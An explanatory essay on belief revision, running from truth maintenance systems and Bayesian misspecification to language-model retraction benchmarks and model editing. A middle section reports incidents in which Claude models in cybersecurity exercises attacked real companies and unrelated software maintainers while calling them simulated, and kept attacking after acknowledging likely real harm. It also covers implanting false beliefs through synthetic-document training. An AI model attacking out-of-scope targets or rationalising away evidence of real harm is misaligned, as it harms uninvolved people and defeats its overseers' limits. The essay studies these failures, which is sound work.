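To use kernel contraction, an agent has to work out its reasons for a belief when it wants to withdraw it. It could instead record them as it reasons. In 1979 Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that records reasons for another program. Whenever the other program draws a conclusion, it sends the system the conclusion and a justification, which is a record of the beliefs it used. The system marks each belief "in" if the agent currently holds it and "out" if it doesn't. Beliefs marked "out" stay in memory, so the agent can still see what it used to believe.

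Such records save a great deal of searching. Shapiro describes a program that has stored 100 assertions when the next one reveals a contradiction. An older method, chronological backtracking, undoes the most recent assertion, tries again, then undoes the one before that. If the fault lies in the third assertion, the program retracts 98 of them to reach it. If the program has recorded justifications, it can trace the contradiction directly to the assertions that produced it.

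Doyle's system can become inefficient when chains of justifications are long, and it works with only one consistent set of beliefs at a time. In response, *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) presented a system that labels each conclusion with the sets of assumptions that support it. The agent holds a conclusion if its current assumptions, called its context, include every assumption in at least one of those sets.

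Suppose the robot assumes that the floor plan is accurate (*F*) and that its battery is new (*N*). From the plan it infers the number of cells (*C*), and from that the number of moves it needs to cross (*T*). It concludes that its battery will last the round trip (*E*), both because the trip is short and because the battery is new. Then it withdraws *F*.

| Belief | Justified by | Label | After the robot withdraws *F* |
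|---|---|---|---|
| *F*: the floor plan is accurate | assumption | {*F*} | out |
| *N*: the battery is new | assumption | {*N*} | in |
| *C*: the corridor has four cells | *F* | {*F*} | out |
| *T*: crossing takes three moves | *C* | {*F*} | out |
| *E*: the battery will last | *T*; separately, *N* | {*F*}, {*N*} | in |

Doyle's system marks *F* "out" and follows the links forward. *C* has no other justification, so it goes "out", and so does *T*. When the system reaches *E*, it finds a second justification that still holds and stops. De Kleer's system only removes *F* from the context, which leaves {*N*}, and doesn't change the labels. *C* and *T* drop out because the context no longer contains {*F*}, while *E* stays because of {*N*}. If the floor plan turns out to be right, the robot puts *F* back into the context and recovers every conclusion without repeating any inference.

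The two systems also differ in how they handle circular reasoning. The robot may also have reasoned from a three-move crossing to four cells, which gives *C* a second justification, *T*. If the system keeps every belief that has another justification, *C* and *T* will support each other after the robot has rejected the floor plan. A system of Doyle's kind therefore has to check that each remaining justification rests on something other than the belief itself. Circular reasoning does no harm in a system that uses labels, because it only adds {*F*} to a label that already contains {*F*}.

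When assumptions lead to a contradiction, de Kleer's system records the set as a "nogood" and avoids any context that contains it. For example, a robot might assume that the floor plan is accurate (*F*), its moves never fail (*V*) and its sensor works (*S*). After three moves from the left end, its sensor reads "neither", which contradicts these assumptions, so it records {*F*, *V*, *S*} as a nogood. Any two of the assumptions can still be true together, so the robot can work out what each pair predicts and keep the results side by side.

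de Kleer developed the idea partly for finding faults in electronic circuits, where a program has the same difficulty. The program assumes that each component works as designed and predicts the voltages. When a measurement contradicts the predictions, at least one of the assumptions behind them is false. The program can then choose the next measurement by how much it would reveal about the assumptions it has not yet checked.

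He also gave a small puzzle to show how much work such records can save. Three variables can each be 0 or 1, and each value requires a long calculation. A program that tries all eight combinations makes 24 calculations, and chronological backtracking makes 14. Only six of these are different, so a program that stores its inferences makes only six.

A label is nearly a list of kernels that the system has computed in advance. Both the label and the list contain minimal sets of beliefs that support a conclusion, and an agent withdraws the conclusion by removing at least one belief from each set. The main difference is that a label reflects only the inferences the reasoning program has made, while kernels depend on everything that follows logically. Almeida and Casals likewise see Doyle's dependency records as a forerunner of kernel contraction and belief bases.

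Doyle's system departs from AGM in one respect: withdrawing a belief can add a new one, contrary to inclusion. This happens because the system allows rules with exceptions, such as "the door is open unless someone has reported it closed". If the robot withdraws the report, it comes to believe that the door is open, which seems right for a robot that has to get through doors.

### Choosing which belief to give up

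Truth maintenance narrows the possible causes of a contradiction to a few beliefs but does not choose which one to withdraw. Shapiro describes a system, SNeBR, that showed these beliefs to the user and let the user decide. An agent working on its own needs a ranking of the beliefs to make that choice.

Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by epistemic entrenchment. A belief is more entrenched than another if it is more useful in inquiry or deliberation, and the agent gives up the least entrenched beliefs first. Laws of nature explain many things, so they usually rank above single facts. Logic also constrains the ranking. "The corridor has four cells" implies "the corridor has more than two cells", so the agent can't give up the second belief and keep the first. The second must therefore rank at least as high as the first.

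Entrenchment ranks beliefs by usefulness, so it could easily protect a false belief that the agent has relied on all along. The robot uses the number of cells in every plan, so its belief about that number ranks high. "My third move succeeded" concerns a single moment, so it ranks low. A robot that follows this ranking will keep attributing its odd readings to failed moves, even if it has the number of cells wrong.

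An agent can reduce this problem by letting the ranking change even when its beliefs do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an operation called improvement, which makes a statement more plausible without yet making the agent believe it. Each odd trip could make "the corridor does not have four cells" a little more plausible, until one more reading is enough for the robot to accept it. The original AGM postulates cover only a single change. Some later proposals cover sequences, but the one Almeida and Casals call radical revision would be dangerous here, because it makes an accepted belief permanent by having the agent stop considering any world in which that belief is false.

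A simpler approach is to divide the beliefs into those the agent may change and those it may not. Makinson suggested this in 1997 and called it screened revision. *Multi-Agent Belief Base Revision* (Lorini and Schwarzentruber, 2021) extends it to several agents, each with a fixed core and a mutable part. An agent ignores new information that contradicts its core. Otherwise it finds every set that contains the new information and as many of its mutable beliefs as possible without contradicting the core. It keeps only the beliefs that appear in all of these sets.

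This rule is cautious. Suppose the robot's mutable part contains "the floor plan is accurate" and "no move has failed", and the robot learns that these can't both be true. One of the largest sets keeps the first belief and the other keeps the second. The sets share only the new information, so the robot loses both beliefs, although it needed to give up only one. Lorini and Schwarzentruber mention that an agent could instead use only some of the sets, such as those with the most members, but that wouldn't help here because the two sets are the same size.

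Their agents can also store beliefs about their own beliefs, an ability an agent needs if it is to doubt its model. In AGM, an agent cannot express that it doesn't believe something, because the sentences in its belief set are only about the world.

It is difficult to decide what belongs in the core. If the core contains "the corridor has four cells", the robot will reject every report of a fifth cell. But with an empty core, one faulty reading could displace any belief. It seems safer to reserve the core for things like arithmetic and keep out any claim about the layout of the world, however certain it looks.

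### Are reasons worth the cost?

Some philosophers doubt that a rational agent has to keep track of the reasons for its beliefs. On the foundations view, it must, because an agent should hold a belief only while it has a reason for it. On the coherence view, the agent's beliefs only need to fit together now. Gilbert Harman defended a version of the coherence view in his 1986 book *Change in View*, partly because people do not keep track of the reasons for most of what they believe.

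The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that belief sets misrepresent the coherence view, although many theorists have paired the two and have paired the foundations view with belief bases. Those who hold that beliefs support one another hardly mean to include "either Paris or Rome is the capital of France", which a person believes only because they believe it is Paris. A belief base does not settle the matter either, because it records which beliefs stand on their own but not how the agent derived the others.

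Each policy can go wrong for the robot. If it keeps reasons, it may not record a second reason for something it already believes. For example, it might learn from the floor plan that there are four cells, and later count four doors without recording that they support the same belief. If it then rejects the plan, it loses the belief despite still having some evidence for it. If it keeps only conclusions, it can reject the floor plan and go on believing in four cells and a three-move crossing, because those two beliefs are consistent with each other.

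The second mistake is worse for an agent that may have to replace its model. The robot can look for the lost evidence again, but it has no particular reason to check a belief whose source it has forgotten. Shapiro notes that justifications are also useful to people, because a system can use them to explain its conclusions.

But labels can get very long. Suppose a conclusion depends on 20 facts, and each fact has two assumptions of its own, either of which is enough to support it. A system like Doyle's stores 41 justifications, two for each fact and one for the conclusion. In de Kleer's system, the conclusion's label lists every way of choosing one assumption for each fact, which makes 2^20, or 1,048,576, sets. To withdraw the conclusion, the agent only has to drop both assumptions behind any one fact, so it never needs most of that list. De Kleer recommended his system for tasks in which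 a program must explore a reasonable fraction of the possible solutions. An agent that is comparing several rival models may fit that description, but one that keeps a single model and occasionally corrects it probably does not.

An agent that stores no reasons for its beliefs must still work out what follows from what whenever it changes its mind. Almeida and Casals describe AGM revision as co-NP-complete in general, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Lorini and Schwarzentruber proved that, for their agents with a core and a mutable part, checking whether a statement holds after a revision is PSPACE-complete. A computer can do this with a reasonable amount of memory, but it may need exponential time.

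Such results concern the worst case. Truth maintenance had practical uses in the 1980s, such as de Kleer's later diagnostic program GDE, but most of the early systems ran only on toy problems. Almeida and Casals think that the theory of belief bases is now mature enough for use in real agents, and that faster computers may make the old algorithms practical at a larger scale. They mean agents that keep an explicit list of beliefs, which a language model does not have in its weights.

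### What withdrawal cannot do

All these operations work on sentences of a language the designer fixed beforehand. AGM takes a belief set and a sentence and returns another belief set in the same language. Even the operation called replacement, which swaps one sentence for another in a single step, requires both to belong to that language.

Whether this matters for the robot depends on how the designer wrote its model. If the model's language has numbers for counting cells, the robot can withdraw "the corridor has four cells" and later accept "the corridor has five cells" when someone tells it so. If the designer instead represented the robot's position by a variable that can take only the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, the limit of four cells is built into the variable, and the robot has no stored sentence to withdraw.

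Logicians can describe the same limit in terms of possible worlds. When an agent withdraws a belief, it starts to consider worlds in which the belief is false. In the AGM setting, a possible world is a complete and consistent description in the agent's language. So a robot that can't describe a fifth cell won't start to consider worlds that contain one, however many beliefs it gives up.

ABC, the repair program that added a slot to the concept of a mother, changes the language itself, which no AGM operation does.

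## Can language models take back what they were told or trained to believe?

A language model holds information in its weights and its context, not in a belief base whose entries a truth maintenance system could mark "out". The weights are billions of numbers adjusted during training, and no single one stands for a particular fact. The context is the text the model is currently working on, such as the conversation so far. Developers can add a store of notes outside the model, but *Agentic Cognitive Depth* points out that an agent with an adequate store can still fail to reconcile new information with what is already stored.

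Researchers disagree about whether a model's internal states are beliefs. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) reviews work in which several groups decoded from a model's internal activity whether a statement was true, though others found that such signals can differ from the model's answers. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that AI systems may not have beliefs that anyone can interpret. For their proofs, they define an agent's beliefs as a causal model of its environment. For the experiments below, it is enough to say that a model believes something if it answers, reasons and acts as though it were true. A model may do one of these without the others, and then the word "belief" isn't very useful.

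### Withdrawing a premise

Park and colleagues tested a very simple form of contraction. They give a model the rule that it should choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. In one example, A has 7 points, B has 9 and C has 5, and B has priority. The model answers B. They then withdraw the statement that B has priority and ask again. The answer should still be B, who has the highest score, much as the robot could still believe that its battery would last after losing one of its two reasons. In half of the cases, the answer should stay the same like this. In the other half, a different candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

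Ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, all chose correctly before the withdrawal. Afterwards they were right in 93.1% of the cases where the answer should change, but in only 46.7% of those where it should stay the same. Picking a candidate at random would be right about 33% of the time.

The 93.1% is less impressive than it looks, because in some of their written explanations the models seem to treat the loss of priority as a disqualification and compare only the other two candidates. A model that always did this would be right whenever the answer should change and wrong whenever it should stay. Qwen3-14B came fairly close, with 100% correct when the answer should change and 17.1% when it should stay. This mistake goes beyond confusing giving up a belief with adopting its negation, because when the answer should stay, B would still have the highest score even if the model had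 learned that B definitely has no priority.

Park and colleagues also adapted three existing tests of reasoning. The table gives the average accuracy of the ten models, in percent.

| Task | First answer | Should stay: answer only | Should stay: brief reasoning | Should change: answer only | Should change: brief reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100.0 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
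| bAbI (tracking changes over time) | 76.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO (logical inference) | 63.1 | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter (logical inference) | 52.7 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

Writing a brief reason before answering helps the models a good deal when the answer should stay the same, but they still get a quarter of the easy candidate choices wrong. On bAbI, the models had more trouble changing an answer than keeping it. The two logic tasks are hard for them even before any information is withdrawn, so some of their later errors are unrelated to the withdrawal.

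When a premise is withdrawn, a logic program derives its conclusions again from what remains. A language model still has the withdrawn sentence in its context, along with the answer it gave when that sentence counted, and has to disregard both. To test whether the earlier answer interferes, the experimenters blocked the last position of the input, from which the model begins its reply, from attending directly to that answer. Accuracy on the candidate choices that should stay rose by only 0.9 percentage points, whereas blocking the original evidence instead lowered it by 12.3 points. The other tasks showed no consistent pattern, and information can reach the reply by other routes, so the cause remains unclear.

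Telling the models to check what evidence remained did little. In cases where the answer should stay the same, it raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 points across the five models given such instructions, compared with 1.4 points for a general request to be accurate. Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) worked far better, and all five models kept the right candidate at least 98.8% of the time. But average gains on the other tasks were only 2 to 6 points, and one model, Llama-3.1-8B, fell from 16.4% to 5.6% on FOLIO. The models may have learned the pattern of these puzzles more than a general habit of rechecking the evidence.

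All ten models are small, at 4 to 32 billion parameters, so the percentages are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. Size alone didn't reliably help within this range. Qwen3-14B kept the right candidate less often than Qwen3-4B, which kept it 29.2% of the time.

### Memories that go out of date

In Park's experiment, somebody tells the model exactly which premise to drop. An assistant that works with one person for months is rarely told this. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, asks how to recover from a leg broken playing basketball. The user never says that they have stopped cycling. The assistant's earlier belief was right when it was formed, so this is a case for update, and the assistant has to infer that an update is due.

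STALE contains 400 such scenarios, placed in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens (word fragments). In half of them, the old and new remarks concern the same thing, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one thing affects another, as with the leg and the commute. For each scenario, the researchers ask a direct question about the old belief, make a request that assumes it is still true, and make another that mentions neither the old fact nor the new one but depends on the change.

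Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the general-purpose models tested in STALE, with 55.2% right overall. GPT-5.4 got 15.7%. Both models date from early 2026, and STALE has no figures for their successors. The table compares Gemini with CUPMem, the STALE researchers' prototype memory system, which runs on a much weaker model, GPT-4o-mini. In each cell, the first figure is for changes to the same thing and the second is for changes that have to spread.

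| Request | Example | Gemini 3.1 Pro | CUPMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about the old belief | Does the user still commute by cycling? | 92%, 69% | 91%, 89% |
| Takes the old belief for granted | Since the user rides every day, can you plan the bike's maintenance? | 30%, 14% | 78%, 75% |
| Depends on the change | Can you suggest a commute plan for this week? | 71%, 55% | 32%, 43% |

When asked, Gemini usually recognized that the old belief no longer held, but it then went along with a request that presupposed it. This looks more like a failure to use what it could have worked out than a lack of knowledge. LightMem, an existing memory system, retrieved the new evidence in 77.5% of the cases with the first two types of request. Yet when a new fact first came in and LightMem retrieved the old fact alongside it, it classified only 3.3% of those old entries as needing a change. The rest stayed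 in memory with the same standing as the new facts.

CUPMem makes that judgment when the new fact arrives. It looks for old entries that the change might affect, including entries about other subjects, and marks each one as active or stale. If the new fact rules out an old value without establishing a replacement, CUPMem records the current value as unknown. Stale entries stay in memory as history, much as Doyle's system keeps beliefs it has marked "out". With these marks, GPT-4o-mini's overall score rose from 8.7% to 68.0%. It still did worse than Gemini at giving advice that fits the new situation, so marking a belief as stale didn't ensure that the model planned without it.

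Some of STALE's scenarios are debatable. In one, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion that dry heat has driven indoors and into a boot, and the assistant is expected to conclude that the user no longer lives there. A cautious assistant might suppose that the user was traveling, or ask. Scores on STALE therefore partly measure how readily a model draws plausible conclusions, and doing so readily isn't always good in an agent that should be careful about its beliefs.

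### Changing a belief in the weights

A correction given in a model's context lasts only as long as that context. Developers have to change the model's weights to change what it believes in every conversation, and there is no list of which weights support which beliefs.

Model editing adjusts selected weights so that the model gives a new answer to a factual question. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argued that nobody had said clearly what a good edit should do to the rest of the model's beliefs. The conclusions a model should draw from a new fact depend on what else it believes, just as Abe and Bob drew opposite conclusions about Ms. Smith's vote from the same news. The researchers trained a language model on a dataset for which they could calculate how an ideal Bayesian reasoner would respond to each edit, and compared the edited model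 with that standard. Their edits generalized poorly to related facts, which left the model with inconsistent beliefs.

Another method imitates how a model originally learned its facts. Developers have a language model write many documents that treat a claim as true, then fine-tune the target model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply this training implants a false claim. They checked whether the model used the claim in estimates several steps removed from it, whether it stood by the claim when challenged or told to scrutinize its own beliefs, and whether its internal activity resembled its activity for facts it had learned normally. Prompting and directly editing the model's weights did not implant claims deeply. Training on synthetic documents often did, but claims that contradicted basic knowledge about the world remained brittle, and the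 model represented them differently from real knowledge.

Developers can replace a belief in a model's weights, along with many of its consequences, at least when the new belief fits reasonably well with the others. This is a problem for an agent that has to find its own mistakes, because it has no record of where a well-implanted falsehood came from, and the falsehood survives the kind of self-examination that might have exposed it. The method also performs revision, which replaces a belief, and not contraction, which only removes one. Documents that assert the opposite of a belief give the model a new opinion, whereas an agent that has merely lost its evidence should end up with no opinion.

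### A false belief about the agent's own situation

In 2026 several of Anthropic's Claude models acted for hours on a false belief about where they were. Anthropic examined the cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September. During cybersecurity exercises, the models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. They broke into real companies' systems, in most cases while describing their surroundings as a simulation.

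One of them, Claude Mythos 5, had plenty of evidence that it was acting on a real system. Anthropic showed the results of its actions one at a time to separate copies of the same model and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. During the incident, the model's written reasoning had clearly treated about 1% of the results as signs of the real internet, attributed 72% to the simulation, and ignored the question for the rest.

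The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the copies had to answer a question that the original model could skip. Part of the difference was also reasonable, since the prompt had ruled out an internet connection and an agent that trusts its prompt should need strong evidence to conclude otherwise. But Mythos 5 went further and treated evidence that its environment was real as evidence of a very good simulation. When outside security scanners reacted to what it had done, it described them as scripted actors in the exercise. "An elaborate simulation" can explain almost any observation, just as "a move failed" can explain any reading in the robot's corridor.

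Anthropic also paused the record of the incident at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after settling on its plan, the model acknowledged that they might in up to about 88% of its answers, but about 180 actions later it did so in only about 15%. Twice during the run, the software replaced the older part of the context with a summary. The acknowledgments fell to almost nothing after the first summary and rose to about 40% after the second, although the internet was real throughout. This suggests that the false belief depended heavily on the text the model had accumulated, and that its weights would have supported a better judgment.

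A second model, which Anthropic used for internal research, did run tests to find out whether the internet was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica, and it reached the same conclusion in 75% of replays. Separate copies of the model judged that 66% of its evidence pointed to the real internet, while the model itself had read only 31% that way. When Anthropic later suggested to the model that its reasoning had been biased, it agreed at least partly in every answer, and in 28% of them it changed its mind about the internet. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed, almost without checking, that the company was part of the exercise.

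In July, Anthropic explained that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when promised that no operator would read the reply, and in 13% without that promise. Anthropic also used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into short descriptions. For 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the description contained some sign that the surroundings were real. The tool's descriptions can be false, and Anthropic treats this evidence as weak.

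A general result by Friedl and colleagues gives another reason to be cautious about what models report. They prove that developers can't be certain of getting an honest agent by training it with feedback that depends only on its behavior, even if the feedback is always correct. An agent that gives the answers its evaluators would rate as true can earn the same feedback as one that reports its beliefs.

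### Correcting the answer without changing the action

If a false belief was driving these actions, correcting it should have stopped them. Anthropic tested this by replaying the incident from just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model wrote that its target might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%.

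The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found a starker example of this in its own test in July 2026. Mythos 5 acted against the maintainers of a real software project who had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the internet connection was deliberate in this case. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model reasoned that the website hosting the project was "genuinely real" but still treated the developers as part of the test. AISI (2026) summarized its follow-up in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and gives the full results in a longer report.

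For that report, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in a simulation. They edited the summary the model was working from, adding statements that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, or that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation. When asked, the model needed about four added statements to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When left to continue, it still attacked in every replay with 16 added statements.

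Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked separately, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question, and it was clear in three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Opus 5.5, the newest Claude model in the comparison, never attacked, but the researchers think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its conduct was being tested.

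Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. It often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. But a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so it isn't evidence either way. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all of which favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model had just been careless, some of its bad arguments would presumably have favored the conclusion that the maintainer was real.

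The models may have held the corrected belief and attacked anyway, or they may have formed it only when a question prompted them to. The second reading has some support, since the models raised the possibility of harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked. However, the replays really were simulations, so a model that suspected this was right. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it suspected this too often. The safest conclusion is that correcting what a model says about its situation does not necessarily change what it does.

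A truth maintenance system could link a plan to the belief that justifies it, so that when the belief is marked "out", the plan is too. Nothing in a language model guarantees such a link. The plan remains in the context as text, and the model may keep following it after the belief is retracted.

More direct interventions did work, at least for a while. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the connection led to the public internet, not a replica, Mythos 5 gave up its original route in every replay, though in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. In AISI's replays, a section headed "do not attack" reduced attacks to 3 in 25. Anthropic also tried a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since.

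## Why is Bayesian updating not enough when the true world is not among the hypotheses?

In the replays of the cybersecurity incidents, Claude Mythos 5 could at least put the right answer into words when someone asked. The robot in the corridor can't, because all its hypotheses have four cells. It learns by Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis *h* after the evidence *e*:

P(*h* | *e*) = P(*e* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*e*)

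P(*h*) is the prior, the probability of *h* before the evidence. P(*e* | *h*) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if *h* is true. P(*e*) is the average likelihood over all the agent's hypotheses, weighted by their priors. Dividing by P(*e*) makes the new probabilities add up to 1, and together they form the posterior.

Bayesian updating never revives a hypothesis with a prior of zero, and it ignores any hypothesis that nobody has formulated, since that hypothesis has neither a prior nor a likelihood. Dividing by P(*e*) makes such a gap hard to notice. If every hypothesis predicted the evidence badly, P(*e*) is tiny, but the posterior probabilities still add up to 1. They show how well the hypotheses did relative to one another, but not whether any of them predicted the evidence well.

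This problem does not arise under realizability, the assumption that the prior gives the true world a nonzero probability. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) cites a theorem by Blackwell and Dubins for this case. If the agent follows a fixed policy, its predictions eventually match the true probabilities, however small the prior probability of the true hypothesis was.

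### Learning a failure rate that does not exist

Suppose the robot starts with a uniform prior on the failure rate *s*, so every value between zero and one is equally likely. It then makes ten trips from the left end to the right, each with the readings "neither," "neither," "neither," "right end."

In a four-cell corridor, the first move of each trip must have succeeded, because the robot left the left end. The fourth must also have succeeded, because the robot arrived at the right end. One of the two moves in between succeeded and the other failed, in either order, so the probability of the readings from one trip is 2*s*(1 − *s*)³.

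Over ten trips, the robot counts 30 successful moves and 10 failures. Its posterior for *s* is a Beta(11, 31) distribution, with a mean of 11/42, or about 0.26. The standard deviation, which measures how uncertain the robot still is, has fallen from 0.29 to 0.07. After 100 such trips, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.02.

The true failure rate is zero, but the robot ruled this out on its first trip because a four-cell corridor without failures can't produce those readings. Its arithmetic is correct, and more trips will only make it more confident that the failure rate is 0.25.

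A very small prior would have prevented this. Suppose the designer had assigned probability 1/1024 to a five-cell corridor in which moves never fail, and the rest to the four-cell corridors. The five-cell hypothesis predicts each trip with certainty. It would have become the more probable one after four trips, and its odds would have been about 33,000 to 1 after ten.

### The closest hypothesis wins

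The robot's error follows a general pattern. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows that, under certain conditions, when no hypothesis is true, the posterior ends up confined to the hypotheses closest to the truth.

The relevant distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, under the true probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of an observation's true probability to its probability under the hypothesis. It is zero only if the hypothesis gives every observation its true probability. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit.

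In the actual corridor every trip gives the same readings, so their true probability is 1 and the divergence is easy to calculate:

| Failure rate *s* in a four-cell corridor | Probability of the readings from one trip | Divergence from the truth, in bits per trip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.086 | 3.54 |
| 0.10 | 0.146 | 2.78 |
| 0.25 | 0.211 | 2.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.125 | 3.00 |

No four-cell corridor comes closer than 2.25 bits. But each trip multiplies the odds of *s* = 0.25 against *s* = 0.10 by about 1.45, so the odds grow by a factor of 40 over ten trips and about 10¹⁶ over a hundred. Bayesian updating makes the agent nearly certain of the best hypothesis it has, even if that hypothesis is a poor one.

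Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) extended the result to much richer families of hypotheses in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*. The result holds only under certain conditions, however. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which the posterior can fail to settle near the closest hypothesis even though the prior gives weight to hypotheses with nearly as small a divergence.

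If several hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle on one. Suppose an agent believes that a coin lands heads either a quarter or three quarters of the time, and the coin is actually fair. Each head multiplies the odds of the second hypothesis by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. After 10,000 tosses, a lead of 100 for either heads or tails is ordinary, and it gives odds of about 10⁴⁷ to 1. But in a long series of fair tosses the lead keeps switching between heads and tails, so the agent will be practically certain that the coin favors heads, later practically certain that it favors tails, and so on forever.

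Gelb gives an example in which even a continuous range of hypotheses doesn't help. An agent assumes that a coin has some fixed bias and considers all biases equally likely. It then sees 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails, and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before. At the end of a long run, the agent gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side it has just been seeing, but the next run consists entirely of the other side. If heads and tails had alternated on every toss, the agent would have settled on 1/2, which is the correct average even though it is wrong about each toss.

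An agent's actions can also change which hypothesis is closest. If the robot only goes back and forth between the left end and the next cell, none of its moves seems to fail, and its estimate of *s* falls toward zero. If it crosses the whole corridor, the estimate rises toward 0.25. Suppose it crosses only while its estimate is below 0.1. Crossing raises the estimate above 0.1, staying near the left end lowers it again, and the robot keeps switching. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study agents that act on a misspecified model and note that the agents' actions sometimes never converge.

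### What Bayesian updating still guarantees

When the true world is not among the hypotheses, Bayesian updating keeps one guarantee, which is about prediction. Suppose an agent loses log₂(1/*p*) bits when something happens to which it gave a probability of *p*, so that it loses 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4, and 10 bits for 1/1024.

The agent's probability for a whole sequence of observations is the sum of P(*h*) × P(*e* | *h*) over all its hypotheses. Since this sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, the agent's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis *h* by at most log₂(1/P(*h*)) bits. If *h* has a prior of 1/1024, the excess is at most 10 bits, however long the sequence is. In their MIRI essay, Demski and Garrabrant compare the hypotheses to experts and the probabilities to the agent's trust in them. The agent shifts its trust quickly enough to copy a good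 expert and stay within this bound.

The robot loses about 25 bits over its ten trips. A predictor that used *s* = 0.25 from the start would lose 22.5, so having to learn the failure rate added less than 3 bits to the robot's loss. This extra loss has no fixed limit, because the robot spreads its prior over infinitely many values of *s*, but it grows only with the logarithm of the number of trips. If the robot had given the five-cell corridor a prior of 1/1024, it would never lose more than 10 bits in total, but without that hypothesis it keeps losing more than 2 bits on every trip.

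Even an agent that predicts perfectly can be wrong about what causes its observations. Suppose one of the robot's hypotheses is a four-cell corridor with a ridge in the floor, so that the robot's first attempt to leave the third cell always fails. This hypothesis predicts every reading on every crossing, in both directions, as well as the five-cell hypothesis does. But if the robot believes the four-cell hypothesis and is told to clean each cell once, it will skip the fourth of the five cells because it thinks it is still in the third.

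The guarantee also covers only the observations that the agent's own actions produce. If the robot starts at the left end and moves right twice and then left twice, it returns to the left end, but the ridge hypothesis predicts the reading "neither". A robot that always crosses the whole corridor never makes this sequence of moves, so it never finds out that the prediction is wrong.

Demski and Garrabrant list other problems that can arise without realizability. Even with bounded loss, probabilities may not match frequencies, estimates of an average may be arbitrarily bad, and the agent may fail to identify what causes what.

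### Including every program

The most direct remedy is to leave no hypothesis out. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior over all computer programs. Each program's prior is the probability that coin flips would produce it as the input to a universal computer, so a particular 10-bit program has a prior of 1/1024. The agent loses at most 10 bits more than that program does, while for a million-bit program the limit is a million bits. A program for a five-cell corridor is hardly longer than one for four cells, so a robot with this prior would soon find the five-cell program.

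Nobody can build such a robot, because no program can calculate the prior exactly. It would have to know what every program eventually does, including those that run forever. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans with a prior of this kind, is uncomputable. AIXI can therefore learn about any computable environment, but it needs more computing power than anything it considers possible. An agent in a world with others like itself must also give some probability to how they really behave, which is known as the "grain of truth" problem. Even for AIXI, the bound on loss covers only its predictions. According to the MIRI essay, the existing proofs that its actions are good assume realizability.

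A designer can limit the prior to short programs that run quickly, but this again excludes some possibilities. Gelb quotes Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, as saying that Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". They assign this belief probability 1 because it holds in all their hypotheses, just as the robot is certain of four cells.

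### Leaving room for what nobody has thought of

The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested in 1970 that a reasoner should set aside some probability for a catch-all hypothesis that none of the listed hypotheses is true. But Bayes' rule requires a likelihood for each hypothesis, and the catch-all doesn't have one.

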